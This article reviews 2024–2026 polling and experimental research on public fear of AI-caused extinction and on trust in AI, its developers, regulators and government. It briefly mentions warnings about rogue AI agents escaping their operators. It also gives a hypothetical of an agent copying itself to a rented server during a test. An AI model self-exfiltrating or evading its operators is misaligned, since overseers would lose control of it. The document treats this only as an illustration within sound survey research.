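# How public fear of AI catastrophe affects trust in AI and in institutions

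## What people fear from AI and whom they trust

Public fear of AI catastrophe is the worry that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity or permanently take control of the future from humans. By the autumn of 2026, most adults in the United States and Britain had told pollsters they shared this worry to some degree. Large shares of people in both countries also said they disliked or distrusted the companies that build AI, or doubted that government could control it.

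Company leaders, scientists and officials all issue warnings about AI, so it matters whether fear reduces trust or distrust causes fear. A warning that reduces trust in the regulator who has to act on it would partly defeat its purpose. If people instead grow afraid because they already distrust whoever is in charge, softer warnings would change little.

### Risk, trust and four things to trust

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Most polls ask only about extinction. Perceived risk is how likely or how serious survey respondents judge a harm to be. Pollsters usually measure it by asking how concerned people are, which is less precise because someone can be very concerned about an outcome they think has a one-in-fifty chance of happening.

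Trust is willingness to depend on someone who could harm you, because you expect them to be competent and well-intentioned. People can expect one without the other. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans in March who should read medical scans, assuming an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Even so, 81% wanted a combination of AI and a human, 14% a human alone and 3% the AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, read this as a lack of trust. It may also be prudence, since two readers can catch more than one can, but few people were ready to depend on the AI alone even if it was more accurate.

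Debates about AI involve at least four kinds of trust. Trust in AI concerns the technology itself, such as a chatbot. Trust in developers concerns the companies that build advanced AI and the people who run them. Trust in regulators concerns the officials who would write and enforce rules for AI, and trust in government concerns government as a whole, including its politicians and parties. The last two are forms of institutional trust, which also includes trust in parliaments, courts and science. A person can use a chatbot every day but think its maker is reckless, or despise the president but want a well-staffed safety agency. Fear might lower one kind of trust without changing another.

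### How many people are afraid

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. The interviews followed a series of public warnings about rogue AI agents, which are programs that act on their own and escape their operators' control.

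Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous agents doing the harm. In response, 52% chose humans and 33% chose autonomous agents. Neither option is specifically about extinction, but the result makes it harder to separate fear from trust, because someone who fears AI in the wrong hands already distrusts some people. For many respondents, fear of AI may therefore already include distrust.

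Other pollsters found similar fears that month. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online on 13–15 September for Politico. Of these, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). CBS News reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that they would rather slow development than stop it (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

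AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September about the pace and control of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. This question comes closer than any other in these polls to the loss-of-control half of existential risk, but it measures what people want from government rather than how likely they think a loss of control is.

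In Britain, the polling company YouGov found in December 2025 that 75% of adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. Of all adults, 29% were very concerned and 45% somewhat concerned, which adds up to 74% because of rounding.

### How much people trust, and whom

YouGov (2026) reported in February that 58% of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all, while 35% trusted it a fair amount or more. Britons were less willing to trust AI to act than to advise. In the December poll, YouGov found that 28% trusted AI to give information or recommendations and 42% distrusted it to do so. For making decisions or taking actions, 14% trusted it and 60% distrusted it. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that only 28.9% of Americans thought generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images, can operate in the public's best interest.

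People trust AI developers even less, at least their leaders. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29% had not so much, for a total of 74%. Only 3% had a lot. In February, the Pew Research Center had asked a milder question, about confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 59% had little or none (The Next Web, 2026). The 15-point gap could come from the seven months between the surveys or from asking about leaders rather than companies. In Britain, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people are not fans of AI companies. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* finds that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

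Pew's February survey found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. This figure can't be compared directly with the one for companies to rank government below business, because "effectively" is about competence and the word used for companies, "responsibly", is closer to intentions. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, which used a broader question, found that 80% of British adults did not trust the government to manage AI.

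AI polls are a weaker guide to trust in government as a whole, because most of their questions are about how politicians handle AI. Labow reports that 31% of Americans approved of President Trump's handling of AI. Asked which party would do better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% said neither could do a good job. This distrust does not extend to all institutions. When YouGov asked Americans in February and March 2026 whom they trusted to use technology responsibly, politicians came last of 14 options at 22%, while 74% trusted health care providers, 67% trusted banks and 58% trusted the military.

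In 2025 Pew found that 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, and some accounts have misreported this as the share who trust AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, got the same 17% a year later when it asked about the next decade, with 42% expecting a negative impact. Both figures measure what people expect from AI, not whether they trust it. A nurse may rely on an AI system's dosage checks and still expect AI to harm the country by destroying jobs, and an investor may expect great benefits from companies he would never trust with his data. When YouGov asked about trust, in the month Annenberg's fieldwork began, the figure was twice as high.

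### How wording moves the answer

Poll results depend on the answers offered as well as the question. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys for the research publication Our World in Data. Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 9% were more excited, 52% were more concerned and 37% were equally both. Quinnipiac's March poll asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, with no such middle answer, and 34% said good and 55% said harm. The positive share was nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's poll as in Pew's, but the negative share was about the same. People who choose a middle answer may therefore be mostly mild optimists, though the questions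 differ in other ways too. Roser found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

Official British figures also show many people choosing the middle answer. The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) found in June that 38% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, 13% saw more benefits than risks, and 43% saw an equal balance. The 38% is far below the 75% of Britons who told YouGov they were concerned about a threat to humanity, because the ONS asked people to weigh risks against benefits, while YouGov asked how worried they were.

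Support for halting AI also depends on which options a poll offers. When Public First asked Americans to choose between pausing development and continuing for the sake of the benefits, 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, which 47% chose. Another 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

Questions about extinction vary the most. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" YouGov did not name AI, which left respondents to think of it themselves. It also asked about something that *will* end the human race, while Quinnipiac's question was about something that *could potentially*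 threaten it, and it is much easier to be concerned about a possible threat than about a certain end.

The figure falls further when pollsters ask how likely extinction is. The Argument, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), reported a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

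The lowest figures come from asking people to name dangers unprompted. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century. An estimated 9% of the public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. In 2023, when YouGov gave Britons a list to choose from, about 17% picked AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but fear looking silly. An earlier American survey by the same organisation shows how little a single average can convey. The median respondent put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15%, but the most common answer was around 1%.

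| Poll | What respondents had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Britain, December 2025 | Concern that AI could eventually threaten humanity | 75% concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, US, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned |
| Public First for Politico, US, September 2026 | Size of the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
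| YouGov, US, February–March 2026 | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% concerned |
| The Argument, US, May–June 2026 | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | 27% likely |
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | Three likeliest causes of extinction, with no list | 9% name AI |

Wording does not explain the whole spread. The polls were taken in two countries between 2024 and late 2026, and their sampling methods differ. Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers, whereas YouGov draws on an opt-in panel, a pool of volunteers, and weights their answers to match the population. Roser left opt-in polls out of his comparison because they can go badly wrong. He cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth; Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel and found 3%. A clean test of wording would give two versions of a question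 to random halves of one sample on the same day.

### Why two high percentages do not show a connection

Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were concerned about survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders, but these figures don't show that the two attitudes are correlated. They are correlated only if concerned people are more likely, or less likely, than everyone else to distrust the leaders. If the attitudes were unrelated, 74% of the concerned would distrust the leaders, as would 74% of everyone else, and 54% of the sample (0.73 × 0.74) would still hold both attitudes.

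The two figures show only that between 47% (73 + 74 − 100) and 73% of the sample are both concerned and distrustful. If the overlap were 60%, then 82% of the concerned would be distrustful, compared with 52% of the rest, which would be a strong link. If it were 50%, then 68% of the concerned would be distrustful, compared with 89% of the rest, so the concerned would be the more trusting group. Distinguishing these cases requires a cross-tabulation, which counts how many people gave each pair of answers.

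In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but did not rank AI among their top issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did rank AI among their top issues. They make up roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely, while 6% of all voters ranked AI that high. Rounding makes the 7% uncertain, but in this poll voters who expected extinction seem to have been hardly more likely than voters overall to treat AI as a top issue.

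Nearly all AI polls are cross-sectional, meaning that they question a sample only once, so they can show that fear and distrust go together but not why. Fear may produce distrust, distrust may produce fear, or something else, such as party loyalty, may produce both. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under a Republican president, the figures were 61% and 74%. Democrats now also express more fear. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. A 2026 survey could easily find that people who fear AI are more likely to distrust the government to regulate it, even if party loyalty entirely explained the correlation.

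A panel survey questions the same people several times. If those who grew more afraid in spring had lost trust by autumn, while those who lost trust in spring grew no more afraid, fear would more likely be the cause. This would not be proof, since a scandal in between could affect one attitude sooner than the other. Pollsters also use "panel" for a standing pool of volunteers or recruits from which they draw a sample. AP-NORC drew its September sample from such a pool, but the poll still measured opinion at only one point in time. Repeated polls show how a country's mood has changed, but even these are scarce. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare.

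Survey experiments test cause and effect directly. Researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, such as an extinction warning or an article on gardening, and then ask everyone the same questions about trust. Random assignment should make the groups alike in party, age and temperament, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the text. But these experiments usually capture only the effect of reading one text once, measured a few minutes later, and participants may have been hearing similar warnings for months.

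### Three views of the connection

On the erosion view, fear lowers trust because someone who comes to believe that AI could kill everyone will conclude that its developers are reckless and that the officials who let them continue are incompetent. Distrust may also spread from a single company to the whole industry or to its regulator, which researchers call spillover.

The distrust-first view instead holds that distrust of those in charge leads people to fear AI. Hardly anyone can inspect an advanced AI system and judge its dangers, so people rely on their opinion of those in charge. Trust transfer means using trust in a known institution to judge whether an unfamiliar technology can be trusted. Where people lack that trust, the technology looks dangerous to them, and they are ready to believe it could cause human extinction.

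According to the oversight view, fear redirects trust more than it destroys it. Frightened people stop trusting developers and want somebody outside the companies to take control, even when they have a low opinion of the current government.

The erosion and distrust-first views disagree about whether fear or distrust comes first. An experiment would support the erosion view if an extinction warning lowered trust, and the distrust-first view if news of company misconduct raised the perceived risk of extinction. Experiments could find both effects, since each attitude may strengthen the other. The erosion and oversight views agree that fear lowers trust in developers but disagree about how it affects trust in regulators, so a study that measures only trust in AI companies cannot decide between them. Testing the oversight view also requires a definition of trust, because people who want a regulator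 to have more power may have confidence in it or may only believe that everyone else is worse.

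## The view that fear of AI erodes trust

According to the erosion view, people who become afraid of AI lose trust in one institution after another, starting with the companies that build it. Most of the theory comes from research on nuclear power and food scares. In the closest experiments on AI, researchers warned people about job losses or unaccountable government decisions, not extinction, so applying the results to existential risk requires a further inference.

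### How blame could spread

Suppose a woman reads that AI could kill everyone and comes to believe it. Unlike an asteroid, AI exists because companies chose to build it, so the developers are the obvious people for her to hold responsible. Some of their leaders have said publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe but have kept building it. She concludes that they are reckless or insincere, and either way she thinks worse of their intentions.

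Then she thinks about the regulator. Its officials look incompetent if they did not know about the danger, and careless or too close to the industry if they knew and did nothing. Ministers and legislators set the regulator's powers and budget, so she begins to doubt them as well. Eventually she loses trust in institutions generally, and wonders why she should believe the same government about vaccines or pensions.

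Each of these steps is reasonable, but she could stop at any point. She may blame a foreign rival for forcing her country's companies to race. Her country may have no AI regulator to blame. She may also decide that AI is unusually hard to govern and still trust the government on pensions. People do judge institutions separately. Americans told YouGov they trusted banks far more than politicians to use technology responsibly.

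She could also change her mind about the danger. It is hard to believe both that AI is likely to kill everyone and that a competent, well-meaning government is letting it happen. Someone who strongly trusts the government may decide that the danger must be exaggerated. The distrust-first view starts from this possibility.

If blame spreads in this way, trust in developers should fall most and trust in government as a whole should fall least. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of frightened people come to distrust developers, 70% of those go on to distrust the regulator, and 70% of those go on to doubt government in general. Then 49% of frightened people would distrust the regulator and 34% would doubt government. A study that measured only trust in government would miss most of the loss of trust.

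### Why lost trust may be hard to regain

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. He and his colleagues gave 103 college students 45 invented news items about the management of a nuclear power plant in their community. The students rated how strongly each item would raise or lower their trust, and bad news had much stronger effects than good news. The good news that raised trust most was the creation of a local advisory board with legal authority to shut the plant down.

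Slovic gave several reasons for the asymmetry. People notice an accident more than a long period of safe operation, because an accident is a definite event. They also give bad news more weight and find its sources more believable. Distrust then persists because people who distrust a company avoid it and so miss the experiences that might change their minds. AI developers face the same problem, since journalists will report a single escaped agent but have little to report about a year without incidents.

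In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon tested the principle with a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. They also found that bad news affected trust more than good news did. But most Britons already opposed genetically modified food, so bad news may have had more effect simply because it agreed with what they thought. When Poortinga and Pidgeon separated people by their existing attitudes, those clearly for or against the technology mostly interpreted events in line with their views. Among people in the middle, bad news still affected trust more than good news did.

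Prior beliefs matter for AI because many people have already made up their minds about its makers. A new warning cannot reduce the trust of the 45% of Americans who already had none in the leaders of AI companies, though earlier warnings may have contributed to their lack of trust. An experiment run now could therefore find almost no effect on trust in developers even if fear had greatly reduced it over the years. A loss of trust would be easier to detect among undecided people, and for institutions that people still trust.

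Neither study concerned AI, and both asked people to predict how invented events would affect them, which people may do badly. An extinction warning also differs from news of an accident that has already happened, because readers must decide whether the forecast is credible before deciding whom to blame.

### How distrust could pass from one company to the rest

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a theory of why some events that hurt few people cause enormous public reactions. Most people learn about hazards from journalists, scientists, campaigners and officials, who choose what to pass on and say what it means. The public then responds, for example by avoiding a product or demanding new rules, and the effects can spread from the company involved to its whole industry, other technologies and public institutions. Kasperson and colleagues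 counted a loss of trust in institutions among these effects. The people who pass on information can also play a hazard down, so that something that kills many people causes little alarm.

If an AI agent copied itself to a rented server during a test and its operator deleted the copy within an hour, the direct harm would be close to nil, but people might take the escape as a sign that nobody can control such systems. A journalist could report it, a campaigner could cite it as proof that every AI company is unsafe, and a legislator could ask why the regulator learned of it from a newspaper. Distrust would then have spread from one company to its competitors and the regulator, although they had nothing to do with the test.

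The theory's weakness is that it fits almost any outcome. If a scare spreads, the theory's supporters can call that amplification, and if it dies out, they can say someone played it down. The theory would support the erosion view only if someone could use it to predict which AI scares will damage trust in the regulator and which will damage trust only in the company.

### Fear for jobs and trust in democracy

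The evidence closest to the end of the blame sequence concerns jobs. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) first analyzed survey data from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Respondents tended to think that AI replaces more jobs than it creates. Those who believed this were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers controlled for their politics, social background and attitudes to technology.

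The tendency was slight, with an average answer of 3.16 on a five-point scale whose midpoint is 3, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*. Labroots (2026) dates the survey to April and May 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, so few respondents could have used a modern chatbot. The survey was also cross-sectional, so it cannot rule out that people already unhappy with democracy were more likely to expect the worst from AI.

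To test cause and effect, Granulo and colleagues ran experiments with nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read that AI would replace human labour and others that it would create jobs. In both countries, those who read about replacement reported greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. A preprint of *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing* describes an earlier experiment with 400 Americans that had results in the same direction. ScienceBlog calls the British effect "very large" but gives no figure, so its size is hard to compare with the effects in other experiments.

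This design does not show how much of the difference comes from a loss of trust. The two groups could differ because the gloomy forecast lowered trust, because the hopeful one raised it, or both. A third group that read neither forecast would have made it possible to separate the two effects.

The experiments also did not test the intermediate steps of the blame sequence. The University of Vienna, where Raff and Fuchs work, says the study did not examine the exact psychological mechanisms behind the effects. Participants may have blamed AI companies, then regulators, then the political system, or they may have thought that mass unemployment would make any democracy work badly, without blaming anyone in particular. Raff suggests that because AI will change the whole economic and social system, seeing it as a replacement for workers can undermine confidence in the political system as a whole.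 If he is right, people may lose faith in the system without first losing trust in developers or regulators.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) studied much the same fear in 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. In October and early November 2024, participants read one of three speeches by a fictitious politician, or no speech. The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and growing gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The optimistic speech predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The balanced speech combined the two.

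Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic speech raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who read the pessimistic speech were also 12.1 points more likely to give job losses as a reason. The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, though the German increase could have been chance.

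The pessimistic speech did not significantly affect people's willingness to sign a petition about AI, and it did not make them think they were more likely to lose their own jobs. Support for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies rose slightly after all three speeches, including the optimistic one, so fear is unlikely to explain those increases.

Battiston and colleagues' survey could have tested the erosion view directly. After the speeches, they asked people to rate their trust in government, political parties, trade unions and tech tycoons from 0 to 10, but they do not report whether the speeches changed these ratings. They also sorted people's written arguments into categories that included mistrust of AI companies and mistrust of politicians, then merged these into broader groups for their main analysis. Their published results show that people frightened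 for jobs want politicians to act, but not whether those people trust politicians any less.

The two studies' findings on political engagement seem to conflict. In the experiments by Granulo and colleagues, people who read about job losses were less willing to engage than those who read about new jobs. But in the larger experiment, people who read the pessimistic speech were about four points more willing to sign a petition than those who read the optimistic one. Signing a petition takes less effort than most kinds of engagement, which may explain part of the difference. Another possible reason is that the pessimistic speech came from a politician who promised to protect workers, which gave worried readers someone to support. If so, how much trust people lose may depend on whether anyone in power offers to address the danger.

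The effects on policy preferences were also short-lived. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining difference between those who had read different speeches. A single speech evidently had little lasting effect, although Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had fallen in the meantime, and a sample that small could have missed a small effect.

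### When the government itself uses AI

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, measured trust in government and included a comparison text without AI. They recruited 1,198 British participants through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read three descriptions of public services, covering tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. The researchers randomly chose one of five versions of each description.

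One version described human officials doing the work, with delays or inconsistent decisions. Another described AI doing it faster and more consistently. The other three versions kept these benefits and added a problem:

- **Dependency:** officials relied on the AI so heavily that they could no longer check it properly.
- **Contestability:** citizens could hardly challenge its decisions.
- **Assessability:** nobody outside the manufacturer knew how it reached them.

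After each description, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether people could trust the government to act in citizens' best interests and to make quick and good decisions. These two questions roughly measure the two parts of trust, good intentions and competence. Participants also rated how much people were losing control over government decisions.

| Version | Trust in government (1–7) | Sense of losing control (1–7) |
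|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| Benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| Benefits and contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| Benefits and assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Compared with the version about human officials, the version with only the benefits raised trust by about half a point, or roughly a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The versions that added a problem lowered trust by the same amount relative to the human version. Adding a problem therefore lowered trust by about a full point, twice as much as the benefits had raised it. This fits Slovic's asymmetry principle, but the added paragraphs were dramatic (one described the tax authority as "at the mercy of the AI system"), and milder ones might have lowered trust less.

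The table also shows that an experiment comparing only good news with bad can overstate the effect of fear. Without the version about human officials, the researchers would have seen a gap of about one point and might have attributed all of it to fear of AI, when half of it came from the good news. The comparison between job-replacing and job-creating AI has the same weakness, although no one knows whether good news also accounts for half of that gap.

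Wuttke and colleagues describe their effects as robust across all three services, but the loss of trust was weaker for welfare. There, dependency lowered trust by 0.24 points and contestability by 0.20, and neither fall was statistically significant. The only clear fall, of 0.40 points, was in the version where nobody understood the AI's decisions.

These results do not show that trust would fall by half a point if Britons learned more about AI. The descriptions asked participants to imagine that their country worked in a certain way, so when they then rated "this country", they may have rated the imagined government rather than the real one. Each participant did this three times in a survey that typically took six and a half minutes, which is very little time for their view of the real government to change repeatedly.

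The descriptions also made it clear who was to blame. In them, the state had laid off its tax officials, or its courts had made an automated risk score almost impossible to challenge, so participants did not have to work out that a dangerous technology reflected badly on the government. In a real case in the Netherlands, tax officials used a biased algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused thousands of families, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Such cases show that people hold governments responsible for AI that governments use, but they are weaker evidence on whether people blame governments for AI that private companies build.

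### News about AI and trust in the technology

Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, studied an earlier step, when people learn about AI and decide whether to trust it. In March and April 2024 they randomly assigned 1,491 American adults to read three short news excerpts about AI or three about other scientific advances. Each set covered language, medicine and personal relationships, and none of the excerpts was about extinction. The medical excerpt in the AI set described a system that detects cervical cancer, and the one in the other set described an RNA-based treatment for ovarian cancer.

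People trusted the AI advances less than the non-AI ones in all three areas. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in relationships, where one group read about companion chatbots and the other about the brain chemistry of romantic love. The advances being compared differed in more than whether they involved AI. Trusting a companion chatbot may mean relying on it for affection, while trusting research on brain chemistry only requires believing the finding.

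The researchers also asked how afraid each excerpt made people feel and estimated how much of the trust gap fear could explain. Their figures imply that fear could explain about 16% of the gap in language, 10% in relationships and 7% in medicine, though the figure for medicine was too small to distinguish from zero. In language, fear explained more than excitement, perceived benefit to humanity or understanding did, but more than half of the gap remained after the researchers accounted for all four. If fear explains so little of people's distrust of AI itself, it is risky to assume that it explains their distrust of AI companies or the government.

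The estimates for fear are weaker evidence than the trust gaps because Nikolova and Angrisani could randomly assign the excerpts but not fear, and participants reported their fear and trust together after reading. Someone may have feared chatbots because she already distrusted them. In their Brookings commentary, *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, the researchers themselves suggest that low trust could feed fears of losing human control and bring political pressure for hasty regulation.

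The experiment did not measure trust in any institution. Low trust in AI also doesn't always stop people from depending on it. *Beyond the machine*, a study of public trust in AI, describes a "trust paradox" in which people are willing to use AI applications they do not fully trust.

### From nearer harms to extinction

The experiments on jobs suggest that a forecast can affect what people say about institutions before any harm occurs. The risk of extinction could only affect trust in advance, because nobody would be alive afterward. The experiment on government services also suggests that people do not judge an AI system separately from the officials who use it. Both findings make it plausible that extinction warnings could lower trust in institutions.

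With existential risk, though, companies build the most advanced AI, and people can usually blame the government only for failing to stop them. Psychologists have often found that people judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. An extinction warning might therefore do less damage to trust in government than the descriptions of tax offices and courts did, and more to trust in developers, which none of these experiments reported. The difference would shrink if a government bought the dangerous system for its army or blocked a law that might have restrained its maker.

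The risk of extinction gives people less reason to suspect officials' motives than the risk of job loss does. When AI replaces workers, employers may gain while employees lose, so an employee can suspect that politicians have sided with the employers. A minister who allowed human extinction would die too, so a frightened voter might think the minister foolish but would have little reason to think he wanted this outcome. Extinction warnings may therefore make people doubt the government's competence more than its intentions. A survey with a single question about trust would not show which of the two had changed.

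Many people also find extinction harder to believe than job losses. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, 66% of those who read no speech expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while in The Argument's poll of American voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction. People who read about job losses are therefore mostly reading what they already expect, whereas many who read an extinction warning doubt it. Those who reject the warning have no reason to blame the regulator and may instead lose trust in whoever issued it.

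People who believe the warning could lose more trust, because letting everyone die is a much worse failure than running a tax office badly. An average can hide this. If 27% of people believed a warning and each lost one point of trust on a seven-point scale, while everyone else lost none, the average would fall by 0.27 points. That is about half the fall in the experiment on government services, even though each believer would lose twice as much trust as the average participant there.

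A direct test of the view that fear erodes trust would have to separate fear from blame. Researchers have already shown people headlines about extinction, but they were testing whether such headlines distract from nearer harms. A new study could give one group a warning that names no culprit, a second group the same warning with news that the regulator had ignored it, and a third the warning with news that the regulator had acted. A fourth group would read about something unrelated. Everyone would then rate their trust in developers, the regulator and the government, immediately and again some months later. If trust in the regulator fell after the plain warning, fear alone would be enough to erode it. If it fell only among people who read that the regulator had done nothing, the cause would be inaction, and a regulator could protect its reputation by acting on the warning.

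## The view that distrust comes first

The distrust-first view holds that distrust of the people in charge of AI leads to fear of it, rather than the reverse. For example, a man who thinks his government mishandled a pandemic and a banking crisis hears that companies are building machines cleverer than people. He can't check whether the machines are safe, and he doesn't trust the people in charge of them, so he concludes that the danger is serious. A neighbour who trusts those people reads the same news and thinks no more about it.

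Ngaire Woods, dean of the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, made this argument about AI in The Manila Times in 2026, citing vaccines as one precedent. The share of Americans who considered vaccination extremely important fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024, and Woods attributes the drop more to declining trust in institutions than to new scientific evidence. If she is right that AI is going the same way, test results showing that a model is safe will not reassure people who distrust whoever publishes them.

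### How trust could determine fear

Siegrist (2000), in *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits*, tested a model of this kind on gene technology, using a survey of 1,001 Swiss citizens. In the model, trust in the institutions that use the technology comes first. People with more trust see larger benefits and smaller risks, and they accept or reject the technology on that basis, so trust affects acceptance only indirectly.

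Siegrist used structural equation modelling, in which researchers draw arrows from causes to effects and calculate the correlations those arrows would produce. A model fits if those correlations are close to the ones in the survey. Siegrist's model fitted very well for both men and women. But a good fit shows only that the arrows are compatible with the data, and a model with some arrows reversed may fit equally well.

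The women in the survey trusted the institutions more than the men did, but they saw at least as much risk. Trust may still have lowered perceived risk within each sex while something else raised it among women. Even so, this matters when comparing countries, because a more trusting group is not always less afraid.

People without technical knowledge also need a way to decide whom to trust. According to *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, they trust those who seem to share their values. A model based on this idea fitted the views of students at the University of Zürich on pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. Likewise, a voter who thinks AI executives care mainly about money could distrust them, and so fear their products, without knowing anything about their safety record.

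If people use trust as a substitute for knowledge, it should matter most for the hazards they understand least. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, found this pattern when 91 people rated 25 technologies and activities. Trust in the authorities was strongly correlated with perceived risk for hazards participants knew little about, and not significantly correlated for hazards they knew well. Trust would then matter a great deal for advanced AI, which hardly anyone understands.

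A much larger replication did not find the same pattern. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) asked 1,070 people, mostly students in Germany and the Netherlands and paid participants in the United States, about 33 hazards ranging from bicycles to asteroid impacts, but not including AI. People did see less risk where they had more confidence in the authorities, but the link was modest. An extra standard deviation of confidence went with 0.16 standard deviations less perceived risk. The link was slightly stronger among people who felt well informed (0.18) than among those who felt ignorant (0.15).

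Pauer and colleagues suggest that people rely on trust when they lack control, rather than when they lack knowledge. The link was a little stronger where people felt they had less control over a hazard than they wanted, but the researchers had not specified this analysis in advance. Control made no difference for hazards that people rarely encountered. Since nobody has experienced extinction, this finding gives little reason to expect trust to matter more for existential risk than for other dangers.

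Gene technology is an imperfect model for AI in another way. People who trusted the companies selling genetically modified food had a reason to relax, because those companies said it was safe, but people who trust the AI leaders who warn of catastrophe have a reason to be more afraid. The distrust-first view therefore applies best to trust in people who offer reassurance or promise to keep the danger under control. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows enough about advanced AI to control it may stay afraid even if they completely trust a regulator's honesty and skill.

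### A general feeling behind both

Fear and distrust could also be correlated without either causing the other. Eiser, Miles and Frewer (2002), in *Trust, perceived risk and attitudes toward food technologies*, considered the possibility that people start with a general feeling about a technology and answer more specific questions to match. Someone who finds genetically modified food repellent would, for that reason, call it risky, doubt its benefits and distrust the officials who approve it.

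Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared this explanation with Siegrist's, using three sets of British data on genetically modified food. They concluded that trust reflected how acceptable people already found the food, rather than making it more or less acceptable to them. People's general feeling about the food also accounted for much of the connection between perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptability.

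This could happen with AI. Suppose that liking AI correlates at −0.7 with perceived risk and at 0.6 with trust in AI companies, and that nothing else connects perceived risk with trust. Perceived risk and trust would then correlate at −0.42 (−0.7 × 0.6), although neither affected the other. Among people who liked AI equally, the correlation would disappear.

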